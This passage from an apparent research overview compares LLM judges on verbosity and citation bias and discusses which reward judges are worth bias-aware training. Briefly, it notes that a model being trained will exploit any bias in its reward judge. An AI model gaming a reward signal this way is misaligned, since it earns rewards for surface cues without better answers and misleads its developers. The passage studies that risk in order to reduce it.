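| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93 |

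Xu and colleagues conclude that a preference for wordiness is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. The pattern is clear, but "absent" is too strong for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The individual values also depend on the prior, so they are useful only for comparing judges. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one set of overviews. The test was also easy for a strong judge, because the best overviews contained no false statements.

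Frontier judges still respond to other cues. When Zhao and colleagues added citations to an answer without changing its substance, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. But when the plain answer was better, all three chose it at least 99.5% of the time. For these judges, citations mainly affect the choice between answers that are otherwise about equally good.

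This kind of bias can still distort results. In a small tournament, GPT-5.5 gave 98 out of 100 points to a system that displayed citations and 67 to one that gave the same answers without them. After the two-call repair, both scored 83. The bias could also affect reinforcement learning, where a model often produces several answers of similar quality to the same prompt, and citations could then decide which ones earn higher rewards.

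### Which judges are worth training

Bias-aware training is most worthwhile for discriminative judges that supply the reward for another model. These judges can't follow a prompt that warns them about bias, they score huge numbers of answers, and the model being trained will exploit any bias they have. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, training these judges on data containing superficial cues meant that the cues misled them much less often, and it only slightly lowered their scores on general benchmarks. The best ordinary preference data available is still the right starting point, because it also improves accuracy.

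Small generative judges are also worth training if they will produce many verdicts and the developer knows which cues matter. Present evidence suggests that one cue-bearing pair for every four ordinary ones is enough. Prompting may be an alternative, but nobody has properly tested it against training. Zhou and colleagues didn't try a warning in the prompt on the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and the smallest judges in the experiments with warnings had 12 and 14 billion parameters. Gemma-3-12B's sudden switch to ties suggests that the exact wording of a prompt may affect small judges' verdicts unpredictably.

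There is little reason to give a strong general model bias-aware training. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a BSR of 10.2% on JudgeBiasBench, about the same as the trained Qwen2.5-7B's 10.8%. Claude was also the more accurate judge, with a clean accuracy of 83.9% compared with 72.1%. A developer who can afford a strong judge can add a mild warning about the cues that matter for the task, and use self-debiasing for the most important verdicts. The developer should test either prompt with the cue on the better answer as well as on the worse one, and include pairs with moderate differences in quality to check for false ties.
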